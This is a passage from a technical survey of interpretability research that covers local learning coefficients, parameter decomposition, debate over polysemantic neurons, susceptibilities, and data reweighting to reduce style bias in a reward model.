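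They also tracked the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss in every direction. Until the end of the grokking phase, the trace rose and fell almost exactly as the LLC estimate did, so during the transition the LLC estimate added little information beyond this simpler measure of curvature.

Once the network had generalized, the LLC estimate kept falling and then levelled off, while the trace began to rise. Cullen and colleagues conclude that weight decay was still simplifying the network internally while making the loss steeper in the directions that remained in use.

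Weight decay can lower an LLC estimate without simplifying the network. In $f(x) = abx$, it moves the weights from $(10, 0.1)$ towards $(1, 1)$, and the estimate falls from 0.45 to 0.08. The trace also falls, from about 100 to 2, so this kind of rebalancing can't by itself explain the late divergence. Cullen and colleagues' explanation fits both curves, but confirming it would require finding the units or connections that became redundant after the network generalized.

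## Removing redundant directions from a single network, 2024 to 2026

An LLC estimate measures the total redundancy around a network's weights but doesn't show which directions are redundant. In 2024 Bushnaq and colleagues, mostly at the safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to find and remove these directions. Redundancy that comes from the architecture is easy to remove, for example by multiplying together the value and output matrices of an attention head, but redundancy that depends on what the network has learned is harder.

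### Where the free directions come from

Suppose the weight $W_{ij}$ carries the activation $h_j$ of one neuron into the input $p_i$ of another. The network's output $f$ changes with this weight at the rate

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial p_i}\,h_j.$$

Redundancy can therefore enter through the activations $h_j$ or through the gradients $\partial f/\partial p_i$.

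Suppose two neurons have activations $h_1$ and $h_2$, with $h_2 = 2h_1$ on every training example. A neuron in the next layer receives $w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 = (w_1 + 2w_2)h_1$, so raising $w_1$ by 2 and lowering $w_2$ by 1 has no effect. Each neuron in the next layer can have its weights adjusted this way separately, so if there are 100 of them, one linear dependence gives 100 free directions.

New inputs might break the pattern $h_2 = 2h_1$, and the choice of weights would then matter. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that weight decay helps here by favoring small weights. If $w_1 + 2w_2$ has to equal 5, the smallest weights are $(1, 2)$. With these weights, if a new input adds 2 to $h_1$ and subtracts 1 from $h_2$, the effects cancel, so this kind of variation, which was absent from the training data, doesn't change the output.

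For the gradients, an example is a network with two neurons that pass on their inputs $p_1$ and $p_2$ unchanged, where the rest of the network uses only the sum $p_1 + p_2$. Lowering an earlier neuron's weight into one of the two and raising its weight into the other by the same amount leaves the sum unchanged. If both receive input from the same 100 earlier neurons, this gives 100 free directions.

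Dependent gradients guarantee only that the loss is flat to second order. Suppose the output is $p_1 + p_2^2$ and the second neuron's incoming weights are all zero. The output then has zero slope in $p_2$, but changing $p_2$ by $\delta$ still changes the output by $\delta^2$ and the squared error by $\delta^4$. Each of those incoming weights adds $1/4$ to the LLC, whereas a weight that had no effect on the loss would add nothing.

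The remaining kind of redundancy involves what Bushnaq and colleagues call synchronized neurons, which are ReLU neurons that are active on the same training examples. Suppose two such neurons both have outgoing weight 1 and receive the inputs $(1, 3)$, $(2, 1)$ and $(-1, -2)$ on three training examples. Together they output 4, 3 and 0. If the second neuron instead receives the sum of the two inputs and the first neuron's outgoing weight is set to zero, the second neuron receives 4, 3 and −3, so the outputs are still 4, 3 and 0. The outputs would differ on the inputs $(1, -2)$, where the original pair outputs 1 and the new pair outputs 0.

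A synchronized pair normally adds two free directions to the usual rescalings. Attention heads can have the same redundancy. If two heads of width 64 always attend to the same positions on the training data, they can exchange parts of their value vectors, which adds up to $2 \times 64^2 = 8{,}192$ free directions.

### Counting parameters at a finite tolerance

Exact dependence and exact synchronization are unlikely in a real network, so Bushnaq and colleagues changed the way they count. They replace the training loss with their behavioural loss, which always has a minimum at the trained setting, even if training stopped early. They also define a learning coefficient at a fixed tolerance,

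$$\lambda(\varepsilon) = \varepsilon\,\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\log V(\varepsilon),$$

and call $2\lambda(\varepsilon)$ for the behavioural loss the effective parameter count.

The paper's example is the loss $c^2w^2 + w^4$ with a small $c$. The two terms are equal at $w = c$, so the parameter count changes at a loss tolerance of around $c^4$. (The paper prints $c^{1/4}$, apparently by mistake.) With $c = 0.01$, that is about $10^{-8}$. At a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the quartic term dominates and $w$ counts as half a parameter, while at $10^{-12}$ the quadratic term dominates and $w$ counts as a whole one.

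Stopping at a finite tolerance makes sense because training leaves noise in the network. In a transformer trained on modular addition, for example, ablating some parts lowers the loss. How to choose the tolerance remains an open problem. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest basing it on the question being studied, for instance by using the variation between networks trained from different random seeds.

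They also argue that redundancy should favour modular networks, whose parts interact little. In the loss $w_1^2w_2^2$, each weight can change without affecting the loss while the other is zero, but moving both away from zero raises it. Free directions in two modules that don't interact can't interfere in this way, so separate modules should have more redundancy in total and a lower LLC.

Connections between modules reduce this advantage, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of their strength. At a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, a connection with weight 1 has its full effect, one with weight 0.1 has half, and one with weight 0.01 has none. An interpreter could therefore look for modules by finding the split that minimises the sum of these logarithmic strengths. The argument is heuristic because it ignores free directions that involve the connecting weights. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that the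 solutions with the lowest LLC might not be modular.

### The interaction basis

To remove redundant directions, Bushnaq and colleagues describe each layer in new coordinates, which they call the interaction basis. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations $h_1 = s + t$ and $h_2 = s - t$. The quantities $s$ and $t$ vary independently, and later layers use only $h_1 + h_2 = 2s$. The method has three steps:

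1. Find the directions along which the activations vary independently, drop any with no variation, and rescale the rest to the same size. This keeps both $s$ and $t$.
2. Measure how strongly the output responds to each direction, rotate the coordinates so that these responses separate, and drop any direction with no response. This removes $t$.
3. Rescale the remaining directions by the strength of their response.

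The one remaining direction is the only one the rest of the network uses. Principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, would put $t$ first if it varied more than $s$.

Mixing the two neurons with an invertible matrix and undoing the mixture in the next layer can change only the signs of the final coordinates, unless two directions have exactly the same importance. Bushnaq and colleagues show that in a deep linear network, each new direction connects to only one direction in the next layer.

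For other networks, the method relies on treating activations and gradients as statistically independent and each layer as separate. It doesn't remove the redundancy of synchronized neurons. It uses little of singular learning theory beyond the motivation and the way of counting parameters. The calculation approximates the curvature of the loss, so it can't distinguish a direction along which the loss is quartic from one along which it is flat.

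In a companion paper, Bushnaq and colleagues tested a variant called the local interaction basis, which measures the response of the next layer instead of the final output. They report that it gave sparse, modular and interpretable representations on toy models but was much less useful on large language models. So removing these linear dependencies isn't enough to make a language model interpretable. One possible reason is that the new basis can't have more directions than the layer has neurons, so it can't separate features in superposition. They suggest that a better method might need more directions than neurons.

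### Splitting the weights into parts

Some of the same researchers then turned to decomposing the weights. *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Lee Sharkey, one of the researchers behind the approach, gives an example of what a list of features can miss. Some networks place the days of the week in a plane, where a rotation turns each day into the next, and listing seven separate features wouldn't show that rotation.

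Parameter decomposition looks for matrices $P_1, \dots, P_C$ that add up to the network's weights:

$$W = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C.$$

Reproducing the network's behaviour on any one input should require as few of these parts as possible, and each part should be simple, which in practice means low rank. A rank-one matrix, for instance, responds to only one direction in its input and produces output along only one direction.

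The square solution in the toy model of superposition has a matrix $W$ with four non-zero columns, one for each input the network represents. A good decomposition can treat each column as a separate part. When one input is active, removing the other three columns leaves the output unchanged, because they contributed only zeros. The method can therefore find four parts in a layer with only two dimensions, which the interaction basis can't do.

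The earliest version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (2025), uses gradients to estimate which parts matter for a given input. It recovered known mechanisms in toy networks, including ones in superposition, but it took a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. Stochastic parameter decomposition, published later that year, learns to predict how much each part matters for each input. It then shrinks the unimportant parts by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same. It worked on slightly larger toy networks.

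Shrinking the parts by different amounts guards against false parts that cancel. A decomposition could include a matrix $A$ and its negative $-A$, neither of which corresponds to anything in the network. A test that removed all the unneeded parts together would not detect them, because removing both has no effect. Removing only one changes the weights and usually the output.

The 2026 version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), searches for the removals that do the most damage. Its developers applied it to a language model with 67 million parameters, about a hundredth the size of the largest Pythia model with an LLC estimate. In an announcement read on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), they report that it can decompose attention layers, which was difficult with earlier methods, and call the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". The work now continues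 at Goodfire, an interpretability company that compares weights to a program's code and activations to its thoughts.

Parameter decomposition has a geometric interpretation, though it doesn't depend on singular learning theory, because its objective contains no learning coefficient or posterior. The method splits a network's weights into parts. If an input doesn't need 20 of them, scaling each one separately by a factor between 0 and 1 produces a 20-dimensional box of weight settings. The method requires the output to stay nearly the same throughout this box. The box has about a million corners, so random tests can easily miss the corner where the output changes most.

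This box is flat for only one input. In the square solution, removing the second column has no effect when only the first input is active but ruins the reconstruction of the second input. The removal raises the loss averaged over all inputs, so the LLC doesn't count this direction as free. Parameter decomposition therefore finds structure that the LLC on the full dataset largely misses.

### Cammarata's claim about neurons

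These methods assume that researchers have to untangle a network before they can read it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argues that they usually don't have to. The essay is about polysemantic neurons, which seem to respond to several unrelated things, and Cammarata describes it as a working hypothesis.

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the image model InceptionV1, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars, which many researchers took as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that cats and cars share. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. These cases matter because almost any two things have something in common, so a proposed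 meaning should also predict what else the neuron responds to.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures as growth from a single concept. One language neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another seemed to respond to "pr", random-looking web addresses and Bengali text, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in his newsletter thezvi. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too.

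His strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. He found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer. When he used a better architecture with the same size and training data, he could easily interpret 99 to 100% of the neurons. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that combined unrelated concepts.

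The evidence from language models is more preliminary. A neuron's output has two sides, positive and negative, called poles. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations to include and what counts as one job. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters but leaves the details to a companion paper.

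In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Mowshowitz points out that 1.7% and 90% aren't like-for-like figures. A fairer comparison is with Cammarata's current view of the same model, reported by the Hindustan Times, that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points, but the tools and the standard for a single meaning may have changed since 2023.

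Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks that standard is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. IBTimes UK quotes him as calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also worries about completeness, since a neuron with a clear meaning can play a different role in combination with others. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs.

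*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports two harsher judgements. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. His figure doesn't directly contradict Cammarata's 90%, because knowing what a neuron responds to is only a small part of knowing what the network does with it.

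### What readable neurons would imply

Other work supports a narrower version of the claim, limited to the neurons in a transformer's MLP layers, which sit between its attention layers. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described with as few of these neurons as sparse autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a long list.

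In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the running vector that layers read from and add to, but not in the MLP neurons. One of her reasons is that VPD found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there were neurons. This is limited evidence because VPD favours decompositions that need few parts for each input.

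If Cammarata is right, redundancy obscures the MLP layers less than Bushnaq and colleagues suggested. The general symmetries of these layers, swapping and rescaling neurons, don't mix the neurons' meanings. The meanings of synchronized neurons can mix, as in the example where the second neuron received either its own input or the sum of both. If trained neurons still have one main meaning each, either this freedom is rare or training tends to settle on unmixed versions. In both cases, an interpreter could read the neurons without changing coordinates first.

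Readable neurons could still be highly redundant. Two duplicate neurons might both respond to mentions of the *Titanic*, and each would be easy to label. The labels wouldn't show whether the network needs both neurons, one or neither. Finding that out requires ablating them or measuring how the loss depends on each neuron's weights.

The claim also has little bearing on attention heads, where the freedom to insert a matrix means no internal coordinate of the values has a fixed meaning in the way a neuron might. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, predicts that researchers will use different tools for different parts of a transformer. He considers MLP layers fairly tractable already and expects parameter decomposition to be most useful for attention.

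## Reading and changing structure through responses to data, 2024 to 2026

An LLC estimate is a single number, which can be the same for networks that run different algorithms. In the two-unit tanh network, varying only the second unit's weights was enough to tell a dead unit from a duplicate. Murfet and several co-workers, many of them at Timaeus, applied this idea of varying only some of the weights to the attention heads of transformers. They then measured how each head's result would respond to a change in the data, and in 2026 they began using those responses to choose training data.

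### Refined learning coefficients

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, defined two refinements of the LLC. The weight-refined LLC lets only one component's weights vary and holds all the others at their trained values. The data-refined LLC measures the loss on a chosen dataset instead of the training data. The two can be combined. If $v$ stands for the component's weights, $u^*$ for the other weights and $L'$ for the loss on the chosen data, the refined LLC is the exponent with which the volume of the set

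$$\{\,v \text{ near } v^* : |L'(u^*, v) - L'(u^*, v^*)| < \varepsilon\,\}$$

shrinks as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. To estimate it, the sampler moves only the component's weights and computes losses on the chosen data.

Wang and colleagues studied the two-layer language model in which Hoogland and colleagues had found five stages of training. Each layer has eight attention heads, which Wang and colleagues first sorted by behaviour. Some attend mostly to the previous token, some to the current token, and two are induction heads. They called the rest multigram heads because ablating them tends to make the model worse at predicting multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens, possibly with gaps.

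They then plotted each head's weight-refined LLC over training and ran a standard clustering algorithm on the curves. The resulting clusters matched the head types. In the second layer, heads with low final coefficients did something simple to describe, such as induction or bracket matching, while heads with higher coefficients had memorised more multigrams.

The heads were sorted by behaviour without using the LLC, so the match is evidence that the coefficient reflects what a head does. But with only eight heads per layer, there are few chances for a mismatch, and "multigram head" is a label for the heads that were left over. A low coefficient also doesn't identify the algorithm, since induction and bracket matching both have one.

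Wang and colleagues ran a sharper test by changing the data. They expected induction heads to have a higher coefficient on code from GitHub than on the training text, because code repeats variable names and syntax. They expected heads that store multigrams rare in code to have a lower one. Both predictions held. The two induction heads had nearly identical coefficients on the training text, but one had a significantly higher coefficient on code, which suggested that it had specialised in patterns common there. Wang and colleagues checked this by ablating each head and looking at the examples where the loss rose most. For the head with the higher coefficient on code, these examples contained more punctuation and special characters.

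They also used refined LLCs to look for cooperation between heads. One attention head can predict a simple multigram, but a longer multigram may need heads in both layers. Wang and colleagues thought this cooperation would probably begin in stage LM3, when the model starts to behave differently from a one-layer transformer, and that it might displace what the heads had stored about simpler multigrams. To track those simpler multigrams, they measured each head's refined LLC on data generated by a one-layer transformer. Early in training, these LLCs were similar to those for ordinary text, as they had expected.

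Using this comparison and other interpretability methods, they concluded that the model contains a previously unknown multigram circuit. The coefficients alone can't establish that, because heads in two layers can change at the same time without passing anything to each other. But if the heads did discard simple multigrams in LM3, this might help explain why the whole model's LLC estimate fell during that stage.

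The usual doubts about LLC estimates apply here too, and Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of the heads more than the values.

### From a derivative to a covariance

Estimating a data-refined LLC takes a separate run of the sampler for each dataset. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the susceptibility, a quantity that uses a single run to give the effects of many small changes in the data. The name comes from physics, where susceptibility measures how strongly a material's magnetisation responds to a magnetic field.

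Suppose we mix a little of another distribution $q'$ into the training distribution $q$, so that the data come from $(1-h)q + hq'$. If $L'$ is now the average loss on $q'$, the loss on the mixture is

$$L^h(w) = L(w) + h\,\Delta L(w), \qquad \Delta L(w) = L'(w) - L(w).$$

Let $g(w)$ be any quantity that depends on the weights. Its posterior average under the mixture is

$$\langle g\rangle_h = \frac{\int g(w)\,e^{-n\beta L^h(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw}{\int e^{-n\beta L^h(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw}.$$

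Differentiating an exponential with respect to $h$ brings down a factor of $-n\beta\,\Delta L$. This happens in the numerator and the denominator, so by the quotient rule

$$\frac{d}{dh}\langle g\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0} = -n\beta\Big(\langle g\,\Delta L\rangle - \langle g\rangle\langle\Delta L\rangle\Big).$$

The bracket is the covariance of $g$ and $\Delta L$. Baker and colleagues define the susceptibility $\chi$ as the derivative divided by $n\beta$, which gives

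$$\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}(g, \Delta L).$$

The averages on the right all use the original data, so one set of posterior samples is enough to compute them without retraining the network. Mixing in new data lowers the posterior probability of parameter settings that do worse on the new data than on the old. If $g$ tends to be large at those settings, its average falls.

To study one component $C$, Baker and colleagues let $g$ be the rise in loss when only $C$'s weights move. The posterior average of this rise is closely related to the weight-refined LLC of $C$, so the susceptibility is roughly the rate at which this coefficient changes as the data change. To study one token $y$ after a context $x$, they put all the probability in $q'$ on that token in that context, so $\Delta L$ becomes the loss on the token minus the average loss. In practice, they sample from the localized tempered posterior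 around the trained network.

### A case with two components and two kinds of token

Suppose half the tokens are words and half are numbers, and the network has two components with one weight each. Let $u$ and $v$ be the distances of these weights from their trained values, and suppose that moving them changes the two losses by

$$\ell_{\text{word}} = 3u^2, \qquad \ell_{\text{number}} = -u^2 + 2v^2.$$

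Component 1 helps with words but hurts with numbers, because moving its weight away from the trained value lowers the loss on numbers. Component 2 helps with numbers and has no effect on words. The average loss rises by $u^2 + v^2$, so the trained setting is a minimum.

With $n\beta = 50$ and no localizing penalty, the posterior for each weight is a bell curve with variance 0.01, and the variance of $u^2$ is 0.0002. Baker and colleagues hold the other weights fixed only inside $g$, but the arithmetic is shorter if we hold them fixed throughout. For component 1 and words, $g$ is $u^2$ and $\Delta L$ is $3u^2 - u^2 = 2u^2$, so the susceptibility is $-2 \times 0.0002 = -0.0004$. The full set is:

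| | Words | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | −0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| Component 2 | 0.0002 | −0.0002 |

The derivative gives the same answer. If we mix in a fraction $h$ of extra words, the loss in $u$ becomes $(1+2h)u^2$ and the average of $u^2$ becomes $0.01/(1+2h)$. The slope of this average at $h = 0$ is −0.02, and dividing by 50 gives −0.0004.

Baker and colleagues first subtract each component's average over all tokens, which is already zero here. They then interpret a negative value as expression, meaning the component helps predict the token, and a positive value as suppression. The negative entries fit this interpretation, but the positive ones are ambiguous. Component 1 does suppress numbers. Component 2 does nothing to words, but its value for words is also positive because it matters less for words than for the average token. So a positive susceptibility needs a separate check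 before we can call it suppression.

### Attention heads in a small language model

Baker and colleagues computed susceptibilities for all 16 heads of the same small language model, using 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets. They arranged the values for each layer in a table with one row per token and one column per head, rescaled the columns to the same spread, and applied principal component analysis.

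The first principal component explained 95.3% of the variance in the first layer and 99.1% in the second layer. The second component explained 1.8% and 0.4%. The heads in a layer therefore respond almost alike to most tokens, and the differences between them are in the small remaining variance.

Small components can still be meaningful. Baker and colleagues looked at the tokens with the largest values in each component and counted how many fitted patterns such as word endings, spacing, closing brackets and induction patterns. An induction pattern is a pair of tokens that has already occurred in the text and whose second token follows the first at most 5% of the time in general. *Patterning* reports that the second component, computed over all 16 heads, separates the induction heads, and the first-layer heads that feed them, from the other heads across random seeds. The separation is less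 clean without the rescaling. Every head's unscaled susceptibility to induction patterns is positive, so the induction heads stand out by its size, not its sign.

The susceptibilities had very little correlation with the loss on each token or with the change in loss when Baker and colleagues ablated a head. They conclude that susceptibilities carry information that those measures lack. Noise would also be uncorrelated with both, but it wouldn't consistently pick out the induction heads across seeds. The low correlation with ablation is still a problem for interpretability researchers, because they usually check what a head does by ablating it. A preliminary comparison with neurons known to promote or suppress particular predictions found no simple relation either.

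A network's measured response to a change in data can depend heavily on which weights are allowed to vary. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, trained a transformer to predict how particles in a box move and collide. They measured its response to a small shift toward states with stronger collision forces. When only the attention heads' weights could vary, the susceptibility was positive early in training, so more collisions would have raised the expected loss. It turned negative at about the time the network's error on colliding particles dropped. When all the weights could vary, the susceptibility stayed flat throughout training.

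### Clusters of tokens

Each token in the small language model has a list of 16 susceptibilities, one for each head. *Embryology of a Language Model* plotted these lists in two dimensions over the course of training using UMAP, a method designed to place similar lists close together. According to *Patterning*, the heads' responses start out much alike and become more specialised, and the cloud of points widens as the induction circuit forms. The plot also has a "fin" of spaces and line breaks, arranged by how many spacing tokens come just before each one.

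*Patterning* tests whether changing the training data changes this picture. One experiment replaced every run of spaces in the training text with a single space and retrained the model. The fin broke up, and its tokens spread across the plot. Another experiment gave each closing curly bracket a 50% chance of becoming a run of up to 50 brackets. The retrained model developed a new fin, arranged by the number of preceding brackets, and its loss on the original text was almost unchanged.

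These experiments confirm that the plot depends on the data in an understandable way, but they are weaker evidence about internal structure. The plot shows the model's responses, and a model that has never seen long runs of spaces will respond to them differently whatever happens inside it.

Andrew Gordon and colleagues extended the approach in 2026 to Pythia-14M, which has about five times as many parameters, and sorted its tokens into clusters by their susceptibilities. One check compared these clusters with features found by sparse autoencoders, which don't use the posterior. According to *Patterning*, half of the clusters matched a feature that sparse autoencoders had found in Pythia-70M. Agreement between such different methods suggests that many clusters aren't artefacts of the sampler. The strength of this evidence depends on how often an arbitrary group of tokens would match something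 on a long list of features. Because the clusters and features came from different models, even a perfect method might not have matched every cluster.

Even a well-confirmed cluster shows only that the same heads matter to a similar degree for a group of tokens, not what those heads compute. For example, a head could help to close both brackets and quotation marks by using one general rule for paired symbols or two memorised rules, and the susceptibilities might look the same in both cases. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires an intervention inside the network.

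*The Loss Kernel* compares examples directly, without choosing a component. In Hitchcock and colleagues' terms, it measures how the loss on one example responds when another example is weighted more heavily. This response is again a covariance over the posterior. In the small case above, with both weights free to vary, the losses on words and numbers have a correlation of −0.45, because component 1 helps one at the expense of the other. A positive correlation would mean that weight changes that raise one loss tend to raise the other. Researchers have proposed measures of this kind for tracing a network's behaviour back to its training examples.

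### Running the calculation backwards

If susceptibilities predict how a change in the data will change the network, they can also suggest which data would produce a desired change. *Patterning* uses its title as the name for this problem. Let $\mu$ be the list of posterior averages being tracked, and let $dq$ be a small change in how much of the data each kind of token makes up. Then

$$d\mu = n\beta\,\chi\,dq, \qquad dq = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu,$$

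where $\chi$ is the table of susceptibilities and $\chi^{\dagger}$ is its pseudoinverse. The pseudoinverse picks the smallest change in the data that achieves the target, or comes as close as possible if no change can.

In the two-component case, suppose we want the average of $u^2$ to fall by 0.002 and the average of $v^2$ to rise by 0.001. The formula gives an increase in the share of words from 50% to 55%. The true changes are a fall of 0.0017 and a rise of 0.0011, because the formula is exact only for very small changes. If we instead want both averages to fall by 0.002, no mixture of words and numbers achieves this. The closest match under the formula is 52% words, with a predicted fall of 0.0008 in the first average and a predicted rise of 0.0004 in the second.

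*Patterning* first applies this to the induction circuit. It scores each training token along the second principal component, where strongly negative scores are associated with induction patterns. It then trains new models in which those tokens have 0, 1, 2 or 4 times their usual weight in the loss, with four random seeds for each weighting.

Induction heads almost entirely failed to form with a weight of 0, and they formed sooner and became stronger with weights of 2 and 4. Models with normal weights usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while models with a weight of 4 often had three. Normal weights gave the lowest loss on the original text, so the extra heads didn't make the model better overall.

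These effects were in the correct direction every time, but the result is easy to explain. Induction heads predict repeated pairs of tokens, so they are unlikely to form when training doesn't reward those predictions. A search for repeated pairs in the text would find many of the same tokens without a sampler. *Patterning* compared its results with unweighted training, not with such a search, so the experiment doesn't establish what susceptibilities add. Computing the susceptibilities also took about 7.7 billion forward passes, roughly 500 times as many as training the model.

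### Two bracket-matching algorithms

The right data are less obvious in the bracket task. In 2025, Li and colleagues trained small transformers to decide whether a sequence of up to 40 brackets is correctly nested. They excluded every training sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting, such as `))((`. Two rules then fit all the training examples. The Nested rule checks the nesting, and the Equal-Count rule only compares the two totals. The omitted sequences show which rule a network has learned, because Nested rejects them and Equal-Count accepts them.

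Both rules classify the training data perfectly, so *Patterning* treats them as solutions with equal loss. The posterior should then favour the one with the lower LLC. To find training examples that would raise the LLC of one solution but not the other, *Patterning* measures susceptibilities for 1,024 training sequences in 30 networks and compares the three networks closest to Nested with the three closest to Equal-Count.

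Two kinds of sequence stood out. "Almost nested" sequences are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in `(()())))`. "Almost equal" sequences have two more brackets of one kind than the other, and closing brackets tend to run ahead of opening ones, as in `)))(()`. Both rules reject all of these, so adding more of them gives the network no evidence about which rule is right.

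The first prediction, that almost-nested sequences would raise the LLC of Nested solutions, was correct, and the LLC of Equal-Count solutions stayed nearly unchanged. The second prediction, that almost-equal sequences would raise the LLC of Equal-Count solutions, was wrong. The LLC fell for both kinds of solution, and the difference between them moved in the intended direction only because it fell more for Nested. *Patterning* suggests that the change in the data may have been too large for a method based on small changes.

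The authors then trained 100 new networks on each dataset and tested them on the omitted sequences.

| Training data | Average accuracy on omitted sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With more almost-nested sequences | 0.004 |
| With more almost-equal sequences | 0.497 |

Nested solutions score near 1 on this test and Equal-Count solutions score near 0. With more almost-nested sequences in the training data, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. The opposite shift, toward Nested, was weaker. *Patterning* attributes this to how common each kind of sequence already was, since 100,000 random sequences contain about 500 almost-nested ones and 3,700 almost-equal ones.

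This is a much better causal test than the induction experiment because the measurements identified a subtle change in the data that had a large effect on the learned algorithm. It also shows that internal measurements at the two solutions can help predict how new networks will generalize.

It doesn't show that the posterior is the reason. Almost-nested sequences look correct until the last two brackets, so a network can reject them only by getting the final count right, and gradient descent therefore strongly favors learning to count. Almost-equal sequences are hard to reject by counting, because the totals are so close, but easy to reject by noticing that a closing bracket came too early, so training favors checking the order. This explanation predicts both shifts without using the LLC, including the one where the LLC prediction failed.

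The results on the original data also fit poorly with the idea that posterior odds determine which solution training reaches. With 200,000 training examples and equal loss, a solution with an LLC lower by 1 would be about 200,000 times as probable as the other, ignoring smaller terms. Yet training produced a substantial number of both. Either the free energies happened to be almost equal, or the starting weights and the order of the data strongly influenced which solution gradient descent reached.

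The argument also assumes equal loss, and even small departures from this matter. Two networks can both classify every example correctly and still differ slightly in confidence, and therefore in loss. Over 200,000 examples, a difference of 0.0001 in average loss changes the log odds by 20, as much as a difference of about 1.6 in the LLC. *Patterning* calls the link between the posterior and gradient descent a hypothesis and presents its experiments as further evidence for it.

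### Debiasing a reward model

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the method to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model scores responses to a prompt, and developers use the scores to train language models. It learns from pairs of responses in which one was preferred to the other. Reward models often favour long or heavily formatted responses, because the preferred responses in the training pairs tend to have those features.

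Wang and colleagues measured this bias with RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs correct and incorrect responses in different styles. In its Easy split, the correct response is the longer or more formatted one. In the Normal split the styles match, and in the Hard split the incorrect response has the advantage in style. They tracked the average loss on each split and computed how it would respond to each of 74,508 training pairs. Their main target asked for a higher loss on Easy and a lower loss on Normal and Hard. Each pair $j$ then received the weight

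$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\chi^{\dagger}d\mu)_j,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. If a weight came out negative, they swapped the preferred and rejected responses and used the positive value.

A second, finer target separated chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety question, giving 15 losses instead of three. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five seeds. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark.

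| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Target with 3 losses | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Target with 15 losses | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

The first target raised accuracy on Hard by 14.2 points, with a standard error of 1.2, and lowered it on Easy by 14.0. The reward model relied less on style, as intended, but it didn't become better at judging content, since accuracy on Normal fell slightly. The gain on Hard was 36.0 points for chat and only 0.3 for code.

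For comparison, Wang and colleagues cite SteerRM, a method that suppresses formatting features found by sparse autoencoders while the reward model runs. Its largest reported gains on Hard were 10.3 points for the main version and 13.2 for a version that, like theirs, used examples from RM-Bench. Those figures come from different reward models, so the methods are at best comparable. SteerRM needs no retraining, whereas computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours.

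Wang and colleagues also tried a baseline that set the weights by length alone. In a single run, accuracy on Hard rose from 42.0 to 72.0, but accuracy on Easy fell from 87.6 to 46.3 and the RewardBench 2 score fell by 9.4 points. This result rules out only the strong version of the length rule that they tested, and they acknowledge that one with a better-chosen strength might do well.

The weights helped Wang and colleagues diagnose a drop in accuracy. With the first target, accuracy fell by 44.1 points on a group of Easy questions that sound alarming but are harmless, and that should be answered in full rather than refused. The team found 2,112 training pairs of the same kind, in which the preferred response was at least twice as long as a rejected refusal. The method had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27 and swapped the labels of more than a quarter of them. When the team reset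 the pairs' weights to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank to 13.3 points and the gain on Hard remained. The finer target avoided most of the drop without this correction, but it lowered the score on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points.

Weights computed for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model also raised accuracy on Hard in other Gemma 2 models, by 16.0 points in the 2-billion-parameter version and 13.6 points in the 27-billion-parameter version. In Llama 3.1, which has a different architecture, the gain was only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. Much of what the weights capture therefore seems to concern the data, or features the Gemma models share, rather than the geometry around one trained network.

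Wang and colleagues acknowledge that neither benchmark was fully held out. RM-Bench supplied both the target and the main test, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when they chose the settings.

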